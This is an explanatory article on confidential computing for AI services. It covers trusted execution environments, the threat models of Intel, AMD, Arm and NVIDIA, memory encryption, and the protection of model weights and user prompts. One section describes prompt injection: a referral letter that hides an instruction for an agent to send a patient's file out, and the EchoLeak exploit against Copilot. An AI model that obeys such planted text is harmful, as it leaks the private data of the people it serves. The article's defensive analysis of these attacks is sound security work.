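# Confidential computing for AI: what it guarantees, against whom, and how its designs are verified

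## What is confidential computing, and why would an AI service use it?

Confidential computing is a way of running software so that the machine's operator cannot read or change the data the software is working on. A mechanism built into the processor closes off part of the machine to everything else on it, including the operating system and administrators. Intel brought the idea to PC processors in 2015. Since 2023 it has also been available on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large AI models, and AI services now use it to protect both the text their users send and the models.

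### Data in use

Engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disk, data in transit across a network, and data in use by a program. Encryption is now routine for data at rest and in transit. Data in use has been the exception because processors work on plaintext, meaning readable, unencrypted data. To search an encrypted document, for example, a program must first decrypt it, and the readable version stays in the computer's memory while the program runs.

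This matters much more in a rented cloud than on a machine one owns. Cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which are software imitations of a whole computer, and many of them share one physical server. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines, allocates their memory and runs them, and whoever controls it can see everything inside them. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can therefore read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, even if the customers encrypt their disks and connections. Hosted AI has the same problem. In an ordinary cloud deployment, the model provider has full access to the user's inputs and to the intermediate values the model computes from them, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution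 in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026).

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by doing the computation inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). The consortium is an industry group founded in 2019, and its members include Intel, AMD, Arm, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft. A TEE is an area of the machine that gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside it or alter the code that runs there. The consortium's definition of outsiders includes other programs on the machine, the operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure.

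Confidential computing requires hardware protection because a breach in one layer of a computer can defeat the protections in every layer above it. A guarantee against the hypervisor therefore has to start below it, in the silicon. "Attested" refers to remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on the software it has loaded. Without such a report, a user could mistake an ordinary machine for a protected one and send it secrets.

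The two main kinds of TEE are enclaves, which protect part of one application, and confidential virtual machines, which protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. (Usage varies, and ANSSI calls both of them enclaves.) The size of the protected area matters because anything inside it could leak the secrets there. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware (low-level software that a manufacturer ships with its hardware) and other software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For an ordinary cloud customer, the TCB includes everything from the processor, through the provider's operating system and hypervisor, to the customer's own application. Confidential computing removes the provider's operating system and hypervisor from the TCB. ANSSI divides what remains into a manufacturer's part, the processor and its firmware, and a user's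 part, the software inside the TEE.

The division is less clear in practice because cloud providers often insert their own code into confidential virtual machines, notably the firmware that starts them. ANSSI found that customers often cannot inspect or replace this code.

### Who hides what from whom

An AI service involves four parties: the user who sends prompts, the developer who trained the model, the cloud operator whose servers run it, and the chip maker who designed the processors. For example, a hospital might send its patient records to a language model to get summaries, and the model's developer might run the model on servers rented from a cloud company.

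| Secret | Owner | Who should not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records and the model's answers | Hospital | Cloud operator, developer |
| Working state the model keeps while it answers | Hospital | Cloud operator, developer |
| Weights | Developer | Cloud operator, hospital |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. The working state includes intermediate values that a language model stores for every token (a word or a piece of one) it has read or written. The model writes its answer one token at a time and uses these stored values to produce each new token. They don't look like text, but the model computes them from the text, and Das and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructed a user's input from values of this kind. A design that encrypted the prompt but not the working state would therefore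 expose the records.

In one possible arrangement using confidential computing, the developer stores the encrypted weights on the cloud company's disks. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine that contains the developer's software. The hardware signs its report, and the developer checks the report before releasing the key to the weights. The software then decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The hospital also checks the report, opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, and sends its records. The cloud company owns every machine involved but sees the weights and records only in encrypted form. Confidential computing doesn't prevent the cloud company from switching the machines off.

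The hospital's records are harder to protect from the developer than from the cloud company. The developer's program has to read the records to summarise them, so it could also keep copies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks a chatbot a medical question. A private channel doesn't help the patient if the software receiving the question forwards it to an insurance company. The hardware's report identifies the program, but finding out what the program does with the records takes other methods.

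The chip maker normally doesn't handle the machine after selling it, so it has no opportunity to see anyone's secrets. But the hospital and the developer both depend on the chip maker, because its signature makes the report believable.

Two of the four parties are often the same company, since a developer with its own data centres is also the operator. In that case, the hospital has a single company to guard against, and the developer uses confidential computing to guard against intruders and its own staff.

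AI companies have their own reasons to want confidential computing, and protecting model weights is one of the main ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put the security of weights first of two main reasons for using it when announcing *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a report on how to build such services. In a conference keynote, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer argued that AI that finds security bugs will give defenders a lasting advantage, but that this advantage depends on the weights of one model and would reverse overnight if they leaked (Clinton, 2026).

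Opinion outside the company is similar. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth among the most important priorities in AI security. The two views are not wholly independent, because Gekker works for Irregular, the security firm that wrote the 2025 report with Anthropic under its former name, Pattern Labs, although the ranking came from the experts.

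### From enclaves to GPUs

Protected areas inside processors are older than the term confidential computing. Most phones have one to guard fingerprint or face data, and a mobile industry group set out the concept in a 2006 standard. Arm's TrustZone, a common design, did not let a remote user check what ran inside. Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions), introduced in 2015, made that check possible. SGX protected only parts of an application, called enclaves, so programmers had to split each application into a trusted and an untrusted part. Programs that used a lot of memory ran slowly, and SGX did not cover GPUs. AMD then introduced SEV (Secure Encrypted Virtualization), which protects a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run in it unmodified. Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA also protect whole virtual machines. Intel has since dropped SGX from its PC processors, and chip makers now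 reserve confidential computing for servers.

For AI, the important step was extending confidential computing to GPUs. Large models run on GPUs, so a protected processor that had to pass its data to an unprotected GPU would have protected very little. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 data-centre GPU, and customers could try it from 2023. According to Allen and colleagues, the mode became generally available in June 2024 and now also covers NVIDIA's later GPU generations.

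### Computing on encrypted data instead

Cryptographers have addressed the same problem without special hardware, by computing on data while it stays encrypted. In homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the prompt, the server adds and multiplies the ciphertexts, and the user decrypts the result. In secure multi-party computation, two or more computers each receive a share of the data that reveals nothing on its own, and they compute the answer jointly by exchanging messages.

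Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are both poorly suited to language models. Much of a model's arithmetic is multiplication by the weights, which both methods handle tolerably. But the model also applies functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, between these multiplications. Homomorphic encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so programmers must replace softmax with polynomials that approximate it. Each multiplication also uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and a slow operation called bootstrapping has to restore it. Multi-party protocols can compute these functions only with many rounds of messages. Das and colleagues found that functions like these account for most of the overhead, although they take little compute in ordinary inference.

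*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models under homomorphic encryption, estimates that they run roughly four orders of magnitude slower than unencrypted models, the difference between a hundredth of a second and a hundred seconds. Recent measurements fit that estimate. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open model with 8 billion parameters (weights) took 366.4 seconds on one H100 to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, about a hundred words. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported times of 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight for the same model and prompt length. The two teams used different encrypted versions of the model, so the drop is not a clean measure of progress. All these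 times cover only reading the prompt, and writing the answer takes additional time.

Cryptographic methods are even slower for larger models. Das and colleagues project that a model with 70 billion parameters, which needs tens of milliseconds per token without protection, would take between about two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method. The two-minute method also requires about 1.4 terabytes of key material in advance. These projections are extrapolated from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, because the largest model anyone has run under conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion since 2024, while production models have passed a trillion. By comparison, Allen and colleagues report that NVIDIA's confidential mode adds under 7% to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

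| Approach | What it costs | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| TEE | Under 7% extra time (8 billion parameters) | The chip maker, and the absence of exploitable side channels |
| Multi-party computation | About two minutes to over two hours per token (70 billion, projected) | That the parties do not pool their shares |
| Homomorphic encryption | 94.5 seconds to read 128 tokens (8 billion) | The mathematics of the cipher, and a server that follows the protocol |

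A side channel is a leak through timing, memory access patterns or another by-product of computing. Homomorphic encryption requires the least trust of the three to protect the prompt, since the server never holds a key that could decrypt it. But Fan and colleagues assume that the server carries out the prescribed computation faithfully, and the Confidential Computing Consortium notes that homomorphic encryption by itself cannot show that it has. Fan and colleagues also leave the weights on the server in plaintext. The hospital might accept that, but it would give the cloud company the developer's model. Some multi-party protocols hide both prompts and weights, but Das and colleagues list this as the kind of protection with the highest overhead.

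Reviewers who compare the methods mostly favor trusted hardware for now. Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, expect large models to run in TEEs today and homomorphic encryption to take over in the long run. Yaluhin (2026), in another review, *SoK*, has more reservations about the hardware. The review scores five families of methods on performance, usefulness and how well they fit the attacker of concern. No family did well on more than two of the three, and none of the trusted-hardware schemes in the review addressed the side channels to which it is most exposed.

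ANSSI reaches a similar conclusion in its practical advice. The agency recommends confidential virtual machines to cloud customers as an extra layer of defence, but says customers who think the provider itself may attack them should not rely on the technology. It advises those customers to find a provider they trust or run the work on dedicated hardware in a building they control.

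## Which attackers does it cover, and which does it leave out?

Confidential computing is defined by three guarantees: secrecy of the data, integrity of the data and code, and signed evidence of what the hardware loaded. Secrecy covers data in the processor's registers as well as in memory. The evidence is a measurement, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the software and its configuration.

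AMD (2020) states the integrity guarantee precisely in its white paper on SEV-SNP, the latest generation of its SEV technology. If a virtual machine can read a private page of its memory, it must get the value it last wrote there. A hostile hypervisor can still corrupt the page, but then the virtual machine gets an error instead of false data. Encryption alone would not achieve this, because a hypervisor could mount a replay attack by saving an encrypted page and later restoring the old copy, which would still decrypt correctly.

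The guarantees cover only the memory that a virtual machine marks as private. The virtual machine exchanges data with networks and disks through shared memory, which the hypervisor can read, so the software inside has to encrypt that traffic itself. Secrecy of the code is optional in the Confidential Computing Consortium's list of TEE properties, so a developer who wants to hide its software as well as its weights has to check that the platform allows it.

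The consortium aims to make it no longer "economically or logically viable" to attack data through the machine's owner or operator, but it concedes that some attackers, such as nation states, may weigh the cost differently. The weights of a leading AI model are worth far more than most of what runs on rented servers, so an attack too expensive to justify against a payroll system may be worthwhile against them. AMD asks readers to treat each description in its white paper as a goal, not a guarantee of performance.

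### What the guarantees leave out

Confidential computing does not guarantee availability. AMD and Intel both made sure that the hypervisor can always take the machine back, because otherwise a customer could lock up a server and the cloud company could not recover it. As a result, the cloud company can withhold resources from any virtual machine or stop it, and both chip makers put that outside their threat models. *Confidential Computing* (Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the main processor designs, lists the same exclusion for Arm's CCA.

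A TEE also doesn't make the software inside it correct or harmless. It runs whatever its owner loads, bugs included, and AMD holds the virtual machine responsible for defending its own interfaces, which is new work for operating systems. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers have traditionally worried about attacks from user programs and from a limited set of outside connections. In a confidential virtual machine, the operating system must also defend against the host it runs on.

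Outputs lose their protection when they leave. If the hospital's summaries go to an outside scheduling service, their secrecy depends on that service.

Side channels are the hardest exclusion to accept, because they can expose confidential data without breaking any rule the hardware enforces. The consortium gives the example of a common method in elliptic-curve cryptography that processes a secret number one bit at a time, performing a doubling for each 0 and a doubling and an addition for each 1. Someone who measures the processor's power use can tell the two patterns apart and recover the whole secret. A dummy addition after every 0 would remove the difference. The consortium therefore treats side channels as a shared responsibility of chip makers, library authors and application developers.

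AMD does not specifically prevent attacks that watch shared processor structures such as caches, and it expects programmers of sensitive code to guard against them in their code. According to *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026), Intel's defence against tampering through the cache can make these attacks slightly worse, because it can give an attacker a finer view of which memory a TEE touches, down to a single 64-byte line. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, which removes one source of such leaks.

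### Six attackers, from weakest to strongest

The weakest attacker is another tenant, a customer whose software runs on the same server. The consortium, Intel and AMD all promise to stop other tenants from reading or changing protected memory, but side channels between tenants remain a gap. GPUs also need protection between tenants. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, cites a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals, in which data left behind in shared GPU memory let one tenant reconstruct another's conversation with a language model.

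Confidential computing exists to protect against a compromised operating system or hypervisor. Early versions of AMD's SEV assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", with bugs but no intent to attack its guests. The later SEV-SNP assumes that the hypervisor, the device drivers and the other virtual machines are all malicious and may be working together. Intel makes a similar assumption for TDX, and assumes that a software attacker can rewrite the tables that translate memory addresses, program devices that access memory directly, and inject false interrupts. These defenses can still fail. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google with Intel's help, found a flaw, since fixed, that let a hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely.

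A malicious cloud administrator who works only through software gets no extra power from the job. Intel's white paper puts administrators, developers and technicians in the same class of attacker as the hypervisor, and puts staff who can touch the hardware in a separate class.

Boot firmware, often called the BIOS, starts the server and sets up its memory, so a malicious version could prepare the machine for a later attack. The consortium, Intel and AMD all treat boot firmware as hostile, but chip makers then have to supply trusted firmware of their own. AMD's runs on a separate security processor. On Arm processors, the trusted firmware includes the monitor, a small program that runs with the highest privilege on the machine. Intel's includes a signed program called the TDX module. Intel also relies on a component called MCHECK to verify the configuration before TDX starts. Swidowski and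 colleagues could not review MCHECK because Intel has not released its source code.

Threat models differ most on attackers with physical access. The consortium counts "basic" physical attacks as in scope, including removing memory chips to analyse them, monitoring the bus (the wires between processor and memory) and plugging hostile devices into existing ports. It excludes invasive work such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope. AMD covers less, because although its encryption can protect against offline analysis of memory chips, it excludes tampering over the memory bus while the virtual machine is running.

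Intel describes the relevant attacker as a cloud company's technician who hooks into the memory bus, but it defends against only part of what that person can do. According to its 2026 paper, Intel partly protects confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect against replay. The simpler of its two memory modes does not protect against physical tampering either. The other mode, which stores a short authentication code with each line of memory, protects against it partly.

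Confidentiality is only partial because the encryption is deterministic. The same 16 bytes at the same address under the same key always produce the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees the memory once learns little, but one who watches it for a while can match recurring ciphertexts to likely contents and build a dictionary. This works best on data with few possible values. In 2025, researchers did this to current Intel servers with an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement kept such attacks out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave the same reason for planning no fix for a different physical attack.

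So Intel, a member of the consortium, excludes a kind of bus monitoring that the consortium's paper includes. Intel's statements are also not quite consistent with each other. Kodalapura, who leads a team of offensive security researchers at Intel, lists "memory probing" among the simple physical attacks that TDX protects against. A customer who read only that summary could easily expect more protection than TDX provides.

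Intel responds to this gap by telling customers who owns the machine. It advises them to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The hospital could then reject a machine whose owner it didn't recognize. The statement would not help a hospital that distrusts the cloud company's own technicians.

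Much of Arm's coverage depends on the companies that build Arm processors. Bertani and colleagues list protection against memory tampering and cold-boot attacks (the offline analysis of memory chips) as depending on the implementation. The monitor is better protected because, under Trusted Firmware-A's *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support*, which covers the open-source reference firmware for Arm processors, the firmware runs entirely from on-chip memory, out of reach of anyone probing the memory modules.

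NVIDIA warned in its release notes for the H100's confidential mode that a sophisticated attacker with physical or superuser access might capture ciphertext and try to break it, because the software could not yet change its keys without a restart of the virtual machine. NVIDIA's claims about which attackers it covers are harder for outsiders to check than the processor makers' claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent analysis, had to piece the system together from scattered sources, and only one component, the GPU's kernel module, was open source.

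The chip maker is the strongest attacker, and nobody defends against it. Intel and AMD both list their own hardware and firmware as trusted. The consortium treats attacks during chip manufacture and key injection as out of scope, but it counts crude changes to a component, such as an added debugging port, as in scope. Running an AI service on GPUs usually means trusting two chip makers, one for the processor and one for the GPU.

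| Attacker | Consortium | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA | NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Operating system or hypervisor | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Administrator using software | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Boot firmware | In scope | In scope, except Intel's own | In scope, except AMD's own | In scope, except the monitor and its boot chain | Left to the processor |
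| Person with physical access | Basic attacks, including bus monitoring | Partial; no replay protection | Offline memory analysis only | Depends on the chip | Warning about captured ciphertext |
| Chip maker | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

### Threats to an AI service

For an AI developer, the first threat is theft of the model's weights. A TEE blocks theft through the hypervisor, but physical attacks remain. A popular service loads the same weights onto many servers, and a thief needs access to only one, so the security of the weights depends on the least secure building where they run.

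Users worry more about their prompts, which are exposed at every point on their way through the service. Forough and colleagues stress that protecting one component does not protect the rest. Even if the model runs in a TEE, data may leave the protected area when it moves from the processor to the GPU, is stored in a database of past conversations, or is sent to an outside tool. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) states more generally that the security benefits grow as customers extend the technology from the server to the network and the application.

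An operator could also secretly replace the model with an altered one or a smaller one that costs less to run. Encryption would not reveal the swap, and the signed evidence can reveal it only if it covers the weights. Intel's TDX measures the initial contents of a virtual machine and provides registers where the running software can add measurements of what it loads later. If the software loads the weights from a disk without recording or checking them, the signed evidence is the same whichever model is running. A matching measurement shows only that the file is the expected one. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned during training, before it was measured, would pass the check and run unchanged.

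### When the model uses outside tools

AI companies increasingly run language models as agents, which plan their own steps, keep memories between sessions and call outside tools. Suppose the hospital's summariser becomes an agent that also consults a drug database and books appointments. In their survey, Forough and colleagues divide the security of such a system into nine goals. The table applies these goals to the hospital and shows how far, according to the survey, a TEE protects each one against a malicious cloud operator.

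| Goal | What it means for the hospital | Help from a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Input confidentiality | The operator cannot read the records the agent takes in | Direct |
| Model confidentiality | The weights and the developer's standing instructions stay secret | Direct |
| Execution integrity | The code that runs is the code the hospital checked | Direct |
| Memory confidentiality | The operator cannot read the agent's working state or past conversations | Direct |
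| Tool-call integrity | Nobody alters a booking on its way out | Partial |
| Message authenticity | A message from another agent really comes from that agent | Partial |
| Provenance | The hospital can trace a drug warning to its source | Partial |
| Freshness | Answers and signed reports are current, not replays | Partial |
| Side-channel resistance | Timing and memory traffic do not give patients away | Partial at best |

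A simple chat service mostly needs the security goals that a TEE directly supports, plus resistance to side channels. Adding tools and other agents brings in the remaining goals, and the TEE helps with those only if every party correctly checks the others' attestation reports. For example, a drug database outside any TEE has no report to check, even if it is trustworthy. If the database runs inside a TEE, its report can prove which software is running, but not that the drug information is correct.

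Prompt injection is a bigger problem because it needs no access to the machine. An attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. For example, a referral letter might include an instruction to send the patient's file to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the file goes out through the agent's own tools while the code is still the code the hospital checked, the memory stays encrypted, and the hardware's report remains valid. Prompt injection also affects systems that don't use TEEs. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

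The survey traces the weakness to how agents choose their actions. Ordinary software follows fixed code and treats what it reads as data, but an agent's model chooses its next action based on what it reads, so an attacker can change the agent's behaviour by changing the text. A TEE directly addresses an operator who controls the hypervisor, but it does not stop an outsider with no privileges who can get a letter into the hospital's files. Limiting that outsider requires controls on what the agent may send and to whom.

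Agents that delegate work to other agents add another difficulty. If the hospital's agent asks a booking agent to arrange a scan, and the booking agent calls the clinic's server, hardware reports can show which code ran at each step. But the agents pass on the hospital's request in ordinary language, and any of them can misread or rewrite it. Forough and colleagues found no standard mechanism that proves the final action stayed within what the user authorised.

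## How does a processor keep its own operator out of a virtual machine?

A program inside a virtual machine reaches memory through two translations. The virtual machine's operating system keeps a page table, which maps the program's addresses to guest addresses in 4-kilobyte blocks called pages. Inside the virtual machine, guest addresses look like real memory locations. The hypervisor keeps a second table that maps each guest address to a host address, the actual location in the server's memory chips.

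On an ordinary server, the second table gives the hypervisor full control. It can find a patient's record and read or overwrite it. It can also edit the table without touching the data, which *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) illustrates with two functions. The function at guest address 0x1000 checks a password. The function at 0x2000 always returns 0, which the calling program interprets as a successful login. A hypervisor that swaps the two table entries makes every login succeed without decrypting or changing either function. AMD's processors were vulnerable to this attack before SEV-SNP, even though they encrypted memory.

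The cloud company still needs its hypervisor to divide memory among customers. AMD, Intel and Arm therefore leave the allocation to the hypervisor and have another component check it. Each company chose a different component, which belongs to the TCB because a flaw in it could restore the hypervisor's access to the virtual machine.

### AMD SEV-SNP

Suppose the hospital's summariser runs in an SEV-SNP virtual machine, and a hostile hypervisor tries to overwrite the page that holds a patient's record. The processor core translates the address as usual, then looks up the resulting host address in the reverse map table. This table has a 16-byte entry for each page, which records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or AMD's security processor. The entry for this page lists the hospital's virtual machine as the owner, so the core raises a fault and the write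 never leaves it. Direct memory writes from network cards and other devices must pass the same check.

The entry also records the guest address where the page belongs, which prevents the password trick. If the virtual machine calls the function at 0x1000 and the hypervisor's table maps that address to the page registered for 0x2000, the core detects the mismatch and refuses the access.

The hypervisor could instead take a page away and assign a different one at the same guest address. It assigns pages in the reverse map table with the RMPUPDATE instruction, which marks every new assignment as unvalidated. The virtual machine cannot use the page as private memory until its own operating system runs another instruction, PVALIDATE. If the operating system keeps track of the addresses it has validated, it will recognise a repeated address and can refuse the page. SEV-SNP's guarantee therefore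 depends partly on the operating system inside the virtual machine, which is the customer's own software.

The core doesn't check the hypervisor's reads against the table, because AMD relies on encryption to make them useless. Each virtual machine has its own key, so a hypervisor that reads the patient's record gets ciphertext. On its Zen 5 processors, AMD added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which addresses the hypervisor's ability to see that ciphertext, according to AMD's *SNPeek* notice. The processor also encrypts the virtual machine's registers whenever it switches to the hypervisor, and checks on return that nobody has altered them.

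The reverse map table takes up 16 gigabytes on a server with 4 terabytes of memory, which is too much to keep on the chip. AMD stores it in ordinary memory and lets it protect itself, since the pages that hold the table have entries that bar the hypervisor from writing to them. This can't work until the entries exist. The security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, covers the gap when the server enables SEV-SNP. Schlüter and Shinde reconstructed the sequence:

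1. The hypervisor prepares the machine and requests the setup.
2. The security processor checks that all the main cores agree on where the table lies and how addresses lead to memory.
3. It blocks the main cores from writing to the table and puts a second barrier in the memory controller, the circuit that connects the processor to the memory chips.
4. It writes the first entries, switches on the checks and lifts the barriers.

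The two researchers found that the barriers had a hole, and that corrupting one entry through it was enough to defeat SEV-SNP.

Afterwards the security processor handles changes that RMPUPDATE does not allow, such as creating a page that is valid from the start. The TCB therefore contains the cores with their microcode (the built-in low-level instructions that carry out RMPUPDATE), the encryption circuits, and the security processor with its firmware. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports a combined overhead for encryption and table checks of about 4% on a standard integer benchmark and 2% on server-side Java.

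### Intel TDX

Intel put more of the checking into a program, the TDX module, which runs in its own processor mode from memory that the hypervisor cannot reach. The module keeps the second translation table for a virtual machine's private pages, and the hypervisor has to call the module to request a change. The module checks its records of what each physical page is used for, such as a virtual machine's data or a control structure. Intel's *TDX Module* documentation calls these records the physical-address-metadata table. The module rejects a request to give one virtual machine a page that another is using, and if it adds a page to a running virtual machine, the virtual machine detects the addition. The password trick fails because the hypervisor cannot swap entries in the second translation table.

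A hostile hypervisor might bypass the module and read the patient's record directly from its host address. TDX gives each virtual machine its own key, and the upper bits of a host address select a key by number. Outside the special mode, the processor treats the numbers reserved for TDX as invalid, so a hypervisor that uses one gets a fault. The hypervisor could instead use one of its own key numbers. But for every 64-byte line of memory, the hardware keeps an ownership bit that records whether the last write used a TDX key. If it did, the hypervisor's read returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

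Intel processors do not check the ownership bit when software overwrites a whole line, so a write by the hypervisor does reach memory and destroys that part of the record. The write also clears the bit, so when the virtual machine next reads the line, it gets the fixed pattern and an error, and the TDX module eventually terminates the virtual machine (Wilke, 2025, *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*). AMD processors block the write instead. The difference matters little to the hospital, because the hypervisor could have stopped its virtual machine anyway.

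On many servers, the ownership bit is stored in the spare memory that holds error-correction data. The processor fetches that data with every line, so checking the bit requires no extra memory traffic.

### Arm CCA

Arm's CCA divides the machine into four worlds. The hypervisor runs in the Normal world, TrustZone software in the Secure world, and the monitor in the Root world. Confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, run in the Realm world.

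Arm calls its 4-kilobyte unit of memory a granule. A table in memory records which world each granule belongs to, and the hardware checks this table after translating an address. If the hypervisor tries to read or overwrite a realm's granule, this granule protection check finds that the granule belongs to the Realm world, and the core raises a fault. The hypervisor therefore cannot read even the ciphertext.

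The granule table does not record which realm owns a granule. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a program in the Realm world that resembles the TDX module, keeps realms apart. It maintains the second translation table for every realm and its own record of how each granule is used. To give a realm more memory, the hypervisor first calls the RMM to hand over a granule. The RMM passes the request to the monitor, the only software that can change the granule table. The hypervisor then calls the RMM again to place the granule at a guest address. The RMM and the monitor are both in the TCB. A flaw in the monitor could open the Realm world to the hypervisor, and a flaw in the RMM could map one realm's memory into another.

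| Decision | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which physical page serves a private guest address | The hypervisor chooses; the core checks the reverse map table; the guest's operating system validates | The TDX module, at the hypervisor's request | The RMM, at the hypervisor's request |
| What happens to a hypervisor's write | The core blocks it | It destroys the data, and the guest's next read fails | The core blocks it |
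| What a hypervisor's read returns | Ciphertext, unless Ciphertext Hiding is on | A fixed pattern | A fault |
| Who maintains the ownership records | Security processor and microcode | TDX module for pages, hardware for lines | Monitor for worlds, RMM for realms |

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026; Das works for AMD) describes Intel's approach as a centralised security monitor in firmware and AMD's as decentralised enforcement in hardware. This difference affects how easily outsiders can inspect the rules. Intel's TDX has most of the policy in one program. To understand how AMD's SEV-SNP starts up, Schlüter and Shinde had to combine official documentation, firmware source code and patents, and they still found undocumented registers and barriers.

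### Memory encryption

The data is plaintext in the processor's registers and caches, where only the access checks keep other software away from it. The memory controller encrypts the data in 16-byte blocks with the standard cipher AES to protect it once it leaves the chip.

Intel uses AES in a mode called XTS, and AMD uses a close relative called XEX. For a block of plaintext P, Wilke gives AMD's ciphertext as

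C = AES<sub>K</sub>(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here K is the virtual machine's key, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. T, the tweak, is a value the hardware computes from the block's physical address and a secret. The tweak changes with the address, so the same record encrypts differently at different addresses, and ciphertext copied to another address decrypts to noise. This works only if the tweak stays secret. On AMD's first server processors of this kind, the tweaks were static and had little randomness, so Wilke and other researchers worked them out and could move ciphertext in ways that still decrypted usefully. Later processors generate new tweaks at every boot.

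The encryption is deterministic because nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. Even without a dictionary of known ciphertexts, someone who watches a block can tell when it changes and when the virtual machine rewrites it with the same value.

That can be enough to extract a key. AMD's guidance for programmers (2022) gives the example of code that makes digital signatures. The code goes through its secret key one bit at a time and swaps two stored values if the bit is 1. Careful programmers write such code to take the same time and touch the same addresses either way, which defeats an attacker who measures timing. But if the bit is 0, the code writes both values back to memory unchanged, so their ciphertexts don't change either. An observer who notes at each step whether the ciphertexts changed can recover the key bit by bit.

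To fix this code, AMD recommends writing the results to new addresses every time, so that the ciphertext changes whether or not the values were swapped. For small secrets, AMD suggests filling the rest of the 16-byte block with a counter or a random number. It also warns against letting a secret straddle two blocks. An 8-byte secret has 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, but if only its first byte falls in a block whose other bytes never change, that block has 256 possible ciphertexts.

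Model weights are harder to recover from ciphertext than keys are. At two bytes per weight, an encrypted block holds eight weights, which have too many possible combinations to match to ciphertexts by simple guessing. The software that decrypts the weights is more exposed, because it handles short keys in predictable ways. A developer who wants to protect a model from someone watching its ciphertext should look first at the cryptographic libraries inside the virtual machine.

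### When a write goes missing

Memory protection involves three properties. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot learn a stored value. Integrity means that whatever the virtual machine reads from an address is something it wrote there. Freshness means that the value is the latest one it wrote. AMD's definition of integrity includes freshness, since it requires a virtual machine to read the value it last wrote, while Intel lists freshness separately as "anti-replay".

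To see why freshness is a separate property, suppose the hospital's software uses one 16-byte block at address a to store whether a patient consents to sharing records. The value v1 means the patient has consented, and v2 means the patient has withdrawn consent.

| Step | What the processor does | What memory holds at a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encrypts and writes v1 | C1 = AES<sub>K</sub>(v1 ⊕ T) ⊕ T |
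| 2 | Encrypts and writes v2, but the write never takes effect | C1 |
| 3 | Reads a and receives C1 | C1 |
| 4 | Decrypts: AES<sub>K</sub><sup>-1</sup>(C1 ⊕ T) ⊕ T = v1 | C1 |

Decryption succeeds in step 4 because C1 is a genuine ciphertext, made with the right key for the right address. The software concludes that the patient still consents and shares the records. Confidentiality has held throughout, and so has integrity in the narrow sense, since the virtual machine did once write v1 at that address. (For a short while after step 2, the processor may still have v2 in its cache and read the correct value. The error appears once the cache has dropped the line.)

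An authentication code does not help. Intel's stronger memory mode uses a secret key to compute a short code from the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership bit, and stores it with the line. C1 is still in memory with its matching code. The ownership bit is also correct, because the virtual machine was the last to write the line. AMD's reverse map table does not help either, because the hypervisor never wrote to the page.

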